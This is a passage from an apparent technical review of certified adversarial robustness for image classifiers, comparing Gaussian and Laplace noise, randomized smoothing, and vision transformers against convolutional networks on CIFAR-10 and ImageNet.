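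Laplace noise caused a second problem. On CIFAR-10 with L = 0.03, a ViT-Tiny had 84.81% accuracy with Gaussian noise and 28.87% with Laplace noise, while a ResNet-50 had 91.62% and 85.26%. PixelDP's Laplace version uses a bound on the first layer's amplification that is loose, especially for patch layers. Enforcing this bound shrank the ViT's signal to about 4% of the noise. Limiting the layer's largest Euclidean stretch instead raised accuracy to 85.50%, but the original Laplace proof no longer applied. Repairing the proof with a simple conversion between norms would have required about a hundred times more noise. Yan and colleagues derived a certificate that avoids this, though its noise has a standard deviation 1.47 times that of the Gaussian version.

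Noise at the input gives much stronger ℓ2 certificates. With the same ViT-Tiny and nearly equal accuracy (about 81%), ordinary randomized smoothing certified 75.75% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.05, while the repaired Laplace version certified 51.65%. The differential-privacy approach is valuable because it is flexible. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats a guided diffusion model as a long chain of private steps. This makes it possible to certify a denoiser that adapts to the image over many steps, and the method improved both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

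### Transformers as base classifiers

Transformers have the highest certified accuracies on ImageNet at radius 1, but only as base classifiers under randomized smoothing, which does not require bounding attention. These results show that large pre-trained transformers work well on denoised images, not that attention is easier to certify than convolution. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed most of the ViT's lead.

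Yan and colleagues' ImageNet experiment also suggests that the classifier's general quality matters. They put a convolutional Inception-v3 and a ViT-Base behind the same noisy front end. With Gaussian noise at L = 0.1, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for Inception and 4.2 for the ViT. At L = 1, it fell by 27.0 and 29.3 points. The ViT was more accurate throughout because it started 3.3 points higher. On CIFAR-10, where both networks were trained from scratch, noise at L = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 22.8 points for the ViT-Tiny and only 11.5 for the ResNet-50, although the ResNet-50 is also much larger. Both experiments measured accuracy under one draw of noise, without certificates.

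Shao and colleagues found a larger advantage for transformers in 2021. With denoised smoothing at σ = 0.25, their ViT-S/16 had 64.8% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for their ResNet-50, and the ViT also had higher certified accuracy. But they trained a separate denoiser for each network and found the ResNet's denoiser harder to train, so the gap may not be due to the classifiers alone. A ViT variant with a different patch layer had lower certified accuracy than the convolutional networks at small radii.

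Transformers have their clearest advantage under a different threat model, in which the attacker may change everything inside a small square patch. The defence classifies many copies of the image, each with most of the picture missing, and takes a vote. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) changed only the base classifier. On ImageNet, ViT-S had 14 points higher certified accuracy than ResNet-50 and was up to 12 points more accurate on the incomplete images. A plausible reason is that a transformer can relate the visible patches directly, while a convolutional network also processes the blank areas between them. This advantage is specific to missing regions, so it should not carry over to Gaussian smoothing, which adds noise to every patch.
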